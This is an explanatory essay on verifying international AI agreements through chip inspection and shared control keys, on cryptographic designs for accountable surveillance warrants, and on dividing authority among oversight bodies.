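*Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites older theory suggesting that well-chosen differences in method can do better than a mixture of models. In the case of the officer who looked up his former wife, a simple program could compare the names he searched with the relatives listed in his personnel file. It would miss most other abuses, but it would flag his search for her even if he entered a valid case number.

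## International inspection of AI and who would control it

A country's own watchdogs cannot reassure its rivals. If the United States limited the size of the AI models its companies could train, it would want proof that Chinese companies were keeping to the same limit, and would not just take a Chinese regulator's word for it. Many people have therefore proposed an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to bombs.

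At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a framework with common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted them to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). But his call leaves the hardest choices to governments: who the inspectors would work for, whether a state could turn them away, and what would follow a bad report. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press governments to make them.

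### What inspectors would look for

The most detailed proposals focus on computer chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and divides the inspectors' work into three jobs: watching the chips at known sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden sites.

Known sites are the easiest to inspect. Seven of the eight proposals would send inspectors to them, and six would allow challenge inspections, which a suspicious party can demand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests jointly monitoring the gates so that nobody can move chips in or out unseen. Washington and Moscow monitored gates this way under their START nuclear treaty. Tracking new chips is also feasible for now, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced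 processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

International inspection is weakest at finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers using public sources could identify which companies owned 15.7 million of them, but had located the buildings that held only 15%. Satellite images can reliably reveal sites with about 10,000 or more H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit of measurement) because such sites need large cooling plants. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features.

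*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. The table gives estimates of how quickly a secret site could reach each limit if every chip did 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed.

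| Chips at the secret site | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | No |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | No |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | Usually, unless disguised |

A secret site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the ban in just over three weeks without showing up on satellite images. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies to find it. Few countries have agencies that can search the whole world, and those that do would control much of what the inspectorate knew, even if every member had an equal vote. The IAEA has the same problem. It discovered the secret nuclear work of Iraq and Iran partly through intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026).

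Secret sites could also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years and 100 in four. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, and check compliance by interviewing researchers and gathering intelligence on them. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but the treaty would then involve monitoring people as well as machines.

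Counting chips measures danger only indirectly. Rost points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, while AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. An inspector who knows how much computation went into a model still doesn't know whether it can help someone design a pathogen. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that counting and capping it like a class of weapons is a mistake. The draft treaty partly avoids this objection by limiting only large training runs and leaving most uses of existing models alone.

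### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. Their treaty would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the inspections. Member states would punish violations, first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with stronger measures if necessary to disrupt a dangerous project.

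Of the five steps of monitoring, the technical body would share two, access and analysis, with national agencies. Two governments would control judgement and most of the consequences, even for countries with no seat on the council. For example, a university in Nairobi with 17 H100s would have to move them to a monitored site under rules Kenya had no vote on.

The draft's supporters concede that governments could misuse the treaty for authoritarian ends, but they think the current race is more dangerous. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good argument against leaving AI companies alone, but it doesn't explain why the council should start with two members or why there should be no outside appeal, since a treaty with a wider council could stop the same race. The supporters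 want a small council because they think fewer governments could agree more quickly to change the limits as the technology changes.

### Lessons from 128 arms agreements

At a 2026 hackathon on AI safety in the Global South, a small team examined whether past inspection systems had spread power or concentrated it. They coded 128 arms-control agreements, drawn from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, for access, recourse and burden (the reporting and compliance work). Access and burden rose almost together, but recourse lagged behind both.

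Powerful states writing the rules to suit themselves would produce this pattern, but it could also have more ordinary causes. Inspectors need declarations to check, so a right to inspect automatically creates paperwork, whereas someone has to ask separately for a right to appeal. Two rivals that inspect each other may also see little need for appeals, because each can respond to an unfair finding by threatening to leave the agreement.

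The team had little time at the hackathon, and counting clauses cannot show whom they affect. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks almost mild when judged by its clauses, although its inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. Clauses of the same type also differ in strength. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) notes that it matters how much inspectors can see, whether they work for the parties or for an independent body, and whether they come automatically or only on request.

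Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed the same 128 agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, at a two-day research event. They found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. The paper uses "independent" loosely, since under some of the agreements it names, such as START, the two parties inspected each other. Even so, both projects suggest that strong inspection is unusual and that inspected states seldom get an equally strong right to object.

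### The nuclear and chemical treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons for all its members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects those members.

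| | Nuclear treaty | Chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is under inspection? | States without nuclear weapons; the five powers only where they volunteer | All members, including the great powers |
| Who decides whether a state has complied? | The IAEA's 35-member board, with some seats for states advanced in nuclear technology | A 41-member council that the members elect |
| Who may contest a finding? | The state can argue before the board, but arbitration doesn't cover the board's most serious findings | The state can comment on reports and argue before the council; going to court takes both sides' consent |
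| Who enforces the rules? | Mainly the UN Security Council, where the five powers have vetoes | Members can suspend a state's rights; grave cases go to the UN |

The chemical treaty is much fairer about who faces inspection and who decides, but only slightly fairer in the recourse it gives an accused state. Under either treaty, that state must persuade a committee of other governments. Enforcement also faces the same obstacle, because states with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* observes. Syria received a mild penalty under the chemical treaty after it used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. It lost some of its rights and privileges under the treaty, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

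Equal rules also do not guarantee equal influence. Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a challenge inspection of any other, and the target has no right to refuse. But an American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. In 2002 the United States also led a campaign to remove the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, who was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the post. An AI inspectorate would need stronger protection for its director, because the states with the most to hide may pay the largest share of its budget.

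India's record suggests that a state will accept inspection more readily if its rivals accept it too. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. It faced sanctions, but in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. But India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared a stockpile of chemical weapons and finished destroying it in 2009. India also had another reason to treat the two treaties differently, because its rival China had nuclear weapons, which made the bomb far more valuable to India than chemical weapons.

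The nuclear treaty has lasted despite India's refusal to join. About 190 states belong to it, its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Members get help with civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building nuclear weapons. An unequal treaty can therefore last for decades if weaker members gain from it, but it may fail to restrain the few states that most want what it forbids.

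A state that leaves a treaty to build an AI it cannot control endangers itself along with everyone else, whereas leaving to build a nuclear bomb may make it safer. The danger from AI gives its leaders a reason to stay in the treaty only if they believe the danger is real.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

States and companies will resist inspections that expose their secrets. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains that a person standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is doing. Some checks therefore require access to the code and data, which may be worth billions of dollars or have military uses.

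Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would rerun parts of the training. One way to do this has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy and of the code and data. A fingerprint is a short number that reveals nothing useful about a file but changes if anyone alters it.
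2. When training ends, the inspectors choose some intervals at random.
3. The developer loads the files for those intervals onto computers in a sealed room, and the computers check them against the fingerprints.
4. The computers repeat the training for each interval and tell the inspectors only whether the results match, allowing for small rounding differences.

If the developer had lied about 1% of the intervals, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including a false one. Nobody would have to read the code. But both sides would have to trust the computers in the sealed room, and the test would cover only the training the developer declared.

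Some recent Nvidia chips already support another method, confidential computing. Such a chip protects its work from outsiders and can sign a statement identifying the software it is running. The Oxford researchers think this works today, on a limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive. They expect that a system that works at scale for the most sensitive computations may take a few years of intense effort to build.

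### Who would hold the keys

A signed statement from a chip is only as trustworthy as the people who control the chip's keys, which are secret numbers that let their holder sign messages or commands. Checks built into chips could depend on several:

- An identity key lets a chip prove that it is genuine. The manufacturer vouches for this key, and a dishonest manufacturer could vouch for a fake.
- A licence key lets its holder renew a chip's permission to run. Three of the eight proposals include such licences, and a chip could stop or slow down when its licence expired.
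- An update key lets its holder change the chip's built-in software, including the part that checks licences.

The update key gives the most power, because its holder could disable the other checks or add new ones without telling anyone. If Nvidia kept the key, the US government might be able to order the company to use it. China would probably not accept that, and the United States would probably not trust keys held in Beijing. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would operate such a system and how states would settle disputes about it.

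States could share a key that controls AI chips through threshold approval, so that, for example, any five of seven had to consent to its use. The effect depends on whether chips run or stop by default. If chips run until five states vote to stop them, three states can protect a violator. If chips stop unless five states vote to renew their licences, three states can shut down everybody's chips, including those in hospitals. People who fear a runaway AI will want chips to stop by default, while people who fear blackmail will want them to keep running.

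At the November summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale. Such a switch would protect a small country from its supplier, whereas one controlled by a US-Chinese council would give two foreign governments power over computers in Barbados.

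Scher and colleagues warn that a chip's owner could decline to install an update, which is one reason they want inspectors to have physical access to chips, at least at first. Keys would therefore reduce the number of inspection visits but not eliminate them.

### Few members or many

The hackathon team also found that bilateral agreements tended to have more inspection and heavier obligations than multilateral ones. Multilateral agreements gave members more opportunity to consult but weaker powers to inspect. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also used the Uppsala database and found that whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral was the best predictor of the type of inspection.

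The best argument for a narrow agreement between the United States and China is that they do most of the world's advanced AI development. They could inspect each other on equal terms, and each would have the expertise to understand what it saw. They could also start without waiting for 190 governments to agree on a text. But such an agreement would last only as long as both countries wanted it. Verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

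A wide agreement helps because secret sites can be anywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years. Local governments can get electricity bills, customs records and building permits much more easily than foreign spies can. Countries that help write the rules also have less reason to shelter companies that break them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part in the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never joined any discussion of AI before.

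Wide membership helps much less if the main developers stay out. Wan and colleagues recommend the method that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, in which willing states set a deadline and let a majority overrule objectors. The ban attracted 111 states, but not the United States, Russia or China. The same result for AI would leave most of the largest computing sites uninspected. Members could pressure companies in those countries by closing their own markets to them. At the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed making market access depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI security.

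The chemical treaty combines wide membership with strong inspection rights, at least on paper. Remote monitoring of chips could also let a large organisation watch many sites without a large staff and reserve visits for suspicious cases. International bodies have used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other, according to a separate analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026).

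Chennery and colleagues advise starting with bilateral oversight between governments and AI laboratories while preparing an international institution. This seems the most practical order, but it risks leaving the first participants in permanent control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly favours building an incomplete system early, with legal powers that let its operators close the gaps quickly when governments are willing. Such a system, like Bostrom's standby surveillance network, could grow much faster than the controls on it. Countries that join later would be safer if the founding text already gave them votes on any expansion and a right to appeal findings to people the founders did not appoint.

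## Technical ways to split access

A treaty can require five of seven states to approve the use of a key that controls AI chips, but a state whose computer holds the whole key can ignore the rule. Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, can enforce the rule by dividing the key among the seven states so that at least five must combine their parts to use it. Governments could use the same technique at home to control who searches private records.

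### Dividing a secret

Suppose three people are to hold shares of the number 7, so that any two of them can recover it but one alone learns nothing. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, in this case 5, and writes:

f(x) = 7 + 5x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each person receives the value of f at a different point:

- The first person's share is f(1) = 12, which leaves 1.
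- The second person's share is f(2) = 17, which leaves 6.
- The third person's share is f(3) = 22, which leaves 0.

The equation describes a line, and any two points determine a line. When the first two people combine their shares, they can calculate that f rises by 6 − 1 = 5 between x = 1 and x = 2. It must rise by the same amount between x = 0 and x = 1, so the secret, f(0), is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

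The first person alone knows only that f(1) = 1. The random number would be 1 if the secret were 0, and 10 if the secret were 2. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one random number, and all eleven random numbers were equally likely, so the first person can't learn anything about the secret from this share, however fast their computer is.

Shamir published the general method in *How to Share a Secret* in 1979. For a threshold of t shares, the equation contains t − 1 random numbers instead of one. Any t shares then determine the secret, and t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. With five shares and a threshold of three, if the holders lost two shares and thieves copied two of the remaining three, the holders could still recover the secret but the thieves could not. Real keys are numbers nearly 80 digits long, so nobody can guess them.

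This basic scheme has two weaknesses. If the second person hands in 5 instead of 6, the first two people calculate a secret of 8 and cannot tell it is wrong, so practical systems add a way to check each share. Whoever reassembles the key could also keep it and use it again without asking. Designers can prevent this with threshold decryption, in which each holder uses their share to do part of the decryption and hands over only the result, so the whole key never has to exist in one place.

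### A search of Anna's messages

Suppose the ministry's server stores staff messages in encrypted form, and five separate bodies hold shares of the key, any three of which are enough. The security agency wants to read what Anna wrote to her friend at the newspaper. A search could go like this:

1. An investigator signs a request that names the messages and gives the grounds for reading them.
2. Each keyholder reads the request, but not the messages, and approves or refuses it.
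3. If three approve, the system adds a sealed copy of the request and the approvals to a public log.
4. The three keyholders each do their part of the decryption for those messages only. Everyone else's messages stay encrypted.
5. On a set date, or when the case ends, a court unseals the log entry. Anna can then find out who read her messages and challenge their reasons.

The seal is a cryptographic commitment. The court combines the request with a long random number, calculates a digital fingerprint of both and publishes only the fingerprint. When it later reveals the request and the random number, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has changed the request. If the court left out the random number, outsiders could guess what was under the seal. For example, a computer could fingerprint all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in minutes and look for a match.

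The log needs protection too, since an official might want to delete an embarrassing entry. A tamper-evident log cannot prevent tampering, but it can make it obvious to anyone who checks. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters entry 400, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 401, and correcting entry 401 creates a mismatch with entry 402. An operator with the only copy could still rewrite everything from entry 400 onwards undetected. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties should therefore each keep the latest fingerprint and compare it with the others', which would also show whether the operator was giving them different versions.

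Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh designed a warrant system along these lines in 2014, when the White House was planning to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and make the National Security Agency get warrants for them. (President Trump later removed Felten from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.) Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution* describes a design with three parties: a data source such as a phone company, an investigator and a court. The investigator learns nothing about a record until the court has issued a valid order for it and published a sealed version. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it and show which record it covered.

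In their design, the phone company does not have to learn which record the investigator opened. This prevents an employee from tipping off a suspect, but it also means the company can't notice when an officer keeps looking up the same woman. The role of the "court" can also be filled by someone outside the judiciary. Felten's examples include a senior FBI official who authorises a request from an FBI agent. The protocol would still work as designed, but the investigator and the person checking him would have the same employer.

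### Finding one phone among 150,000

A warrant for a named person is no use when the police do not know whom they are looking for. To catch bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI collected the numbers of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been at all three, and its owner was one of the robbers. No procedure existed to show whether the FBI kept or shared the other numbers.

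Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed an "intersection warrant" that would reveal only the phones on every list. Their method uses encryption in layers that the agencies can add and remove in any order:

1. A repository stores the phone numbers under one layer of encryption from each of three agencies. This encryption includes random numbers, so the same phone looks different on each list and nobody can compare the lists.
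2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer and adds a new one with a temporary key. The new encryption always turns the same number into the same code. The other agencies' layers keep the number hidden while this happens.
3. When all three have finished, a phone that was near all three banks has the same code on every list.
4. The agencies count the matches. If there are only a few, they remove the temporary layers from those codes and read the numbers.

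If there are far more matches than expected, any one of the three agencies can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read any of the matches. All three must therefore agree before anyone can be identified. The designers suggest choosing one agency from each branch of government.

*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) extends the idea to tracing a suspect's contacts. If everyone phones 30 people, a search three steps out from the suspect covers about 27,000 people. The warrant therefore limits the number of steps. It also stops the search from continuing through numbers with too many contacts, because one call to a popular pizza restaurant would otherwise link the suspect to all its other customers. The agencies receive the list encrypted and can compare it with other lists, such as the phones near a crime scene, before they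 identify anyone.

A court might still object to the search itself. On 5 August 2026 Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, ruled that no warrant for the records of every phone near a tower can be constitutional, according to Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026). The government had narrowed its request to phones that connected to at least two of the towers near six crime scenes. Reeves replied that phone companies would still have to search everybody's records to find those phones, and that narrowing the results afterwards could not justify the search.

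An intersection warrant also processes everybody's records, so by his reasoning it may be unlawful even with encryption. Defenders of these warrants could answer that people lose little privacy if no official can read their numbers. The ruling binds no other court, and Arnold & Porter note that courts disagree about whether collecting such records is a search.

### Public proof about secret orders

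American judges often seal the orders that let police obtain someone's emails or other data, so that the suspect doesn't find out. Many then stay secret permanently because the courts forget about them. Secrecy also makes the orders easier to forge. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposed that judges, police and companies all post to one public log. A judge who issues an order posts a cryptographic commitment to it and the date on which the seal expires, so the public knows when to ask for the document. When the police send the order to a company, they post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request matches the order without revealing anything else about either. For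 example, the proof could show that the email address in the request is the one the judge approved, without revealing the address.

A prosecutor who forged an order could not produce this proof, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment, and the company should refuse the request. In a quiet district, revealing that a particular judge had approved surveillance might alert a criminal gang. To avoid this, the police could prove that the request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without identifying which.

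Anyone who kept the random numbers used to create the system's keys could forge proofs, so Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions create the keys jointly. The proofs are then reliable if at least one institution behaves honestly and destroys its random numbers. Stephen Smith, the judge whose complaints about sealed orders inspired the project, called it a proof of concept and hoped that court administrators would adopt the idea, according to MIT CSAIL (2018).

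### Learning one answer without the data

A monitor often needs only one fact from a large collection of private data. "Structured transparency" means designing a system so that the monitor learns that fact and nothing else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) presents it as a way to get more use out of sensitive data without giving up more privacy.

For example, the public might want to know how many surveillance orders judges issued last year, but each judge wants to keep her own number secret. Suppose three judges issued 4, 9 and 2 orders. Each judge splits her number into three random-looking parts that add up to it modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and sends one part to each of three servers.

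| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 61 | 83 | 60 | 4 |
| Judge B | 35 | 12 | 62 | 9 |
| Judge C | 90 | 47 | 65 | 2 |
| Server's total, last two digits | 86 | 42 | 87 | 15 |

Each server publishes only its total. The three totals add up to 215, and the last two digits, 15, are the right answer. No server learns how many orders any judge issued, and even two servers together could not work it out from the parts they received. Frankle and colleagues built a system that works this way, with the twelve regional courts of appeals as the servers. The judges' numbers stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts is honest.

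The method cannot verify the numbers that judges enter, so Judge B could type 9 without having issued 9 orders. Combining the answers to several questions can also reveal an individual judge's number. If someone learns that the three judges issued 15 orders in total and that Judges A and B issued 13 of them, then Judge C must have issued 2. Somebody therefore has to decide which questions to allow, and whoever decides has some of the power the system was supposed to remove.

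More complicated questions take much longer. The agency that scans Anna's ministry wants software that can analyze the meaning of sentences, which is far harder than adding numbers. A more practical design might let an AI model read the messages inside a sealed computer and require three approvals before any person sees what it flags. Anna would then have to trust the computer and whoever decides what the model looks for.

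### How long the calculations take

The published tests suggest that computing time is not the main obstacle for simple searches and statistics.

| Task | Size of test | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the phones on every list, first version | 150,000 numbers | 116 minutes | Segal and colleagues |
| The same task, improved version | 150,000 numbers | 10.5 minutes | Segal and colleagues |
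| Trace a suspect's contacts | 937 numbers | 7 seconds | Segal and colleagues |
| Trace a suspect's contacts | 27,338 numbers | 110 seconds | Segal and colleagues |
| Add up judges' orders | 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds | Frankle and colleagues |
| Count judges above a cut-off | Hundreds of judges | Tens of minutes | Frankle and colleagues |
| Prove that a request matches one of many orders | 1,000 orders | About 2 minutes | Frankle and colleagues |
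| Check that proof | 1,000 orders | 0.3 seconds | Frankle and colleagues |

Felten reports only that the warrant system he designed with Kroll and Boneh was "reasonably fast" on data covering a whole country.

Encryption still adds a lot of computation. The largest contact search returned 149,535 numbers. At the average rate Segal and colleagues measured, the phone companies' computers would have needed about 2.4 hours of processor time for that search, whereas without encryption they needed less than ten seconds. Because many processors worked at once, the encrypted search finished in about ten minutes, which is short compared with most criminal investigations.

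These were laboratory tests. The contact searches used data from a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, and a single computer simulated all the judges, using made-up numbers. The contact-tracing tests also assumed that everyone followed the protocol. The results show that the mathematics is fast enough, but not whether court staff could keep a key safe for twenty years.

### How much protection three of five gives

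Suppose any three of five keyholders can open a record, and each has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are captured, which makes abuse possible, is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The risk is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one keyholder could act alone. But if the same authority appoints all five, it may be able to capture them together. A 5% chance of that would raise the total risk to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%.

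A higher threshold reduces the risk of abuse but makes it easier to block lawful requests. The last column of the table is based on each keyholder having an independent 10% chance of failing to approve a lawful request, perhaps because of illness or a mistake.

| Approvals needed out of 5 | Abuse possible, separate appointments | Abuse possible, one appointing authority | Lawful request blocked |
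|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

If one authority appoints all the keyholders, raising the threshold from three to four hardly reduces the risk of abuse, because there is still a 5% chance that all of them are captured. But it would increase the number of blocked requests from about 9 to 81 in every 1,000. A government would gain much more by changing who appoints the keyholders.

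Capture also usually lasts longer than absence. Three captured keyholders can open any record until someone replaces them, while an investigator whose request fails because a keyholder is ill can try again next week. Three captured keyholders can also block requests, such as one to read the messages of the minister who appointed all five.

A lost key can block access permanently. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's encryption experts, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key to the results. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could secretly read people's votes. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, and nobody could decrypt the results (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association had to hold the election again, from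 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). Requiring only two of the three parts would have saved the first election, but it would also have let any two trustees read the votes. Losing the key to monitoring records could do more lasting harm than a repeated election, because a court might lose the only record of a crime.

The keyholders also need time to read what they approve. The FBI searched the Section 702 database for Americans 7,413 times in 2025. If each request took 15 minutes to read, each keyholder would spend about 1,850 hours a year reading them, roughly one full-time job. At the 2022 level of 119,383 searches, each keyholder would need about 16 full-time staff. Keyholders with fewer staff would be tempted to approve requests unread or let software recommend an answer.

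### What cryptography cannot do

Software that requires three approvals cannot protect people from an unjust law. Suppose parliament makes it a crime to tell a newspaper that bridge inspections are late. Three honest keyholders applying that law would have to open Anna's messages. Richard Stallman, a campaigner for free software, made a similar objection in a comment on Felten's article. He wrote that once a state treats a whistleblower as a criminal, it has grounds for a warrant, so the location of the database does not matter. He argued that whistleblowers need ways to communicate anonymously, which would also protect some people whom the police have good reason to find.

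Cryptography also cannot stop keyholders from colluding. If three of the five secretly agree and obtain a copy of the encrypted messages, they can decrypt them on another computer without leaving an entry in the log. Segal and colleagues accept that if all three agencies in their design colluded, the public would be no better protected than it is now. A phone company could also bypass the encryption by handing over its customers' numbers, which it holds in readable form.

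Frankle and colleagues concede that no log can force people to record what they do. If the police lie about a request, the company may notice and tell the judge, but if the police and the company cooperate, they can leave the log empty. They propose that judges check the log for the right entries whenever prosecutors present the requested data as evidence. This would discourage the police from using unlogged data in prosecutions, but it would do little about intelligence agencies, whose information may never reach a trial, or about a prosecutor who only wants to read someone's messages.

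An agency can also avoid these controls by building or buying a second system. Even if it needs three approvals to see a phone company's location records, it may be able to buy similar records from a data broker without any approval. It can also keep copies of the records it opens lawfully, and after a few years those copies may form a database that no keyholder controls. For the approvals to work, a government therefore has to ban the purchases, set a date for deleting the copies, and send inspectors with access to all of the agency's computers, including undeclared ones.

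## Dividing authority among institutions

Inspectors who can search all of an agency's computers are powerful monitors themselves, so somebody has to check them, and somebody else has to check that person. No country can pay for an endless chain of monitors, but if the chain ends, nobody checks the last one.

### Guardians who check one another

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, discussed this problem in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* One solution is to arrange the guardians in a circle, so that each watches the next and none goes unwatched. For example, an auditor could watch the police, the police could watch a court for bribery, and the court could watch the auditor. If the auditor exposes a police chief, the chief cannot punish the auditor directly and would have to pressure the court. Two guardians who watch only each other are less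 reliable, because each can retaliate directly and both may prefer to keep quiet.

A circle of guardians fails if all its members collude. It also does little about a guardian who doesn't bother to look, because when violations are rare, a guardian who marks every file "nothing found" without reading it will nearly always be right.

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, David Rahman (2012) proposed a solution to this second problem. The person in charge occasionally tells a worker, in secret, to break the rules, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. Suppose it costs an inspector $100 in time and effort to check a file properly, and 2% of files contain a planted violation. Checking a file then earns the inspector 2% of the reward on average, so the reward must be at least $5,000 to cover the $100. If a careful check finds only 80% of the planted violations, the reward must be at least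 $6,250.

If 200 of 10,000 files were planted cases, rewards of $5,000 each would total $1 million, the same amount that checking all the files costs the inspector. An employer could therefore pay the rewards in place of part of the inspector's salary. The employer would also have to deduct money for false accusations, because otherwise an inspector could collect every reward by flagging every file.

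Airports already use something similar. Some X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, and supervisors see which screeners notice them. Undercover tests can also reveal a system's failures. In 2015, American news outlets reported that investigators had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

However, whoever plants the tests can warn the inspector or avoid testing for certain abuses. A minister who uses the system to spy on opponents won't plant test cases of that abuse. Secret tests therefore work well against laziness but poorly against capture. To guard against capture, a watchdog that the minister does not control would have to plant the tests, so several guardians are still needed.

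### Ways to divide the work

Designers can divide authority in several ways, and each tends to fail in its own way.

| Design | What it divides | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies for access, judgement and sanction | The steps of a single case | Each body assumes that another has checked |
| Rival monitors | The same step, among competitors | The rivals share an interest in silence |
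| A control branch outside the executive | Oversight from the rest of government | One party captures the appointments |
| Polycentric oversight | Authority among many levels and kinds of institution | Nobody is responsible for the gaps |
| Institutionalised distrust | Power inside each body and over time | Procedures become formalities, and rotation drives out experts |

If authority were divided among separate bodies in Anna's case, an archive outside the security agency would hold the ministry's messages, an independent panel would judge what the agency found in them, and only the ministry could suspend her, so the agency could not punish her alone. But the archive might release her messages because it expects the panel to review the case later, and the panel might trust the agency because the archive accepted its request. To prevent this, each body must answer a separate question and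 give its own reasons.

Rival monitors do not need to be honest, because each has a motive to expose the other. Political parties rely on this rivalry when they send observers to watch the vote count. It works well against fraud by one party, but not against something that benefits all of them, such as secrecy about politicians' expenses. AI evaluators could compete similarly if a regulator paid one for finding serious problems that another had missed.

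Some constitutions put watchdogs in a separate branch. Taiwan's Control Yuan can impeach officials and audit public spending. The president nominates its members for six-year terms, with the legislature's consent. South Africa's Public Protector investigates misconduct in government. In 2014 Thuli Madonsela, then the Public Protector, found that President Jacob Zuma had benefited improperly from state-funded work on his private home. The Constitutional Court ruled two years later that he had to comply with her findings, and he repaid some of the money. Courts then set aside several reports by her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, whom parliament removed in 2023 for misconduct and incompetence. Both women had the same legal powers, so a strong constitutional position does not guarantee a good watchdog.

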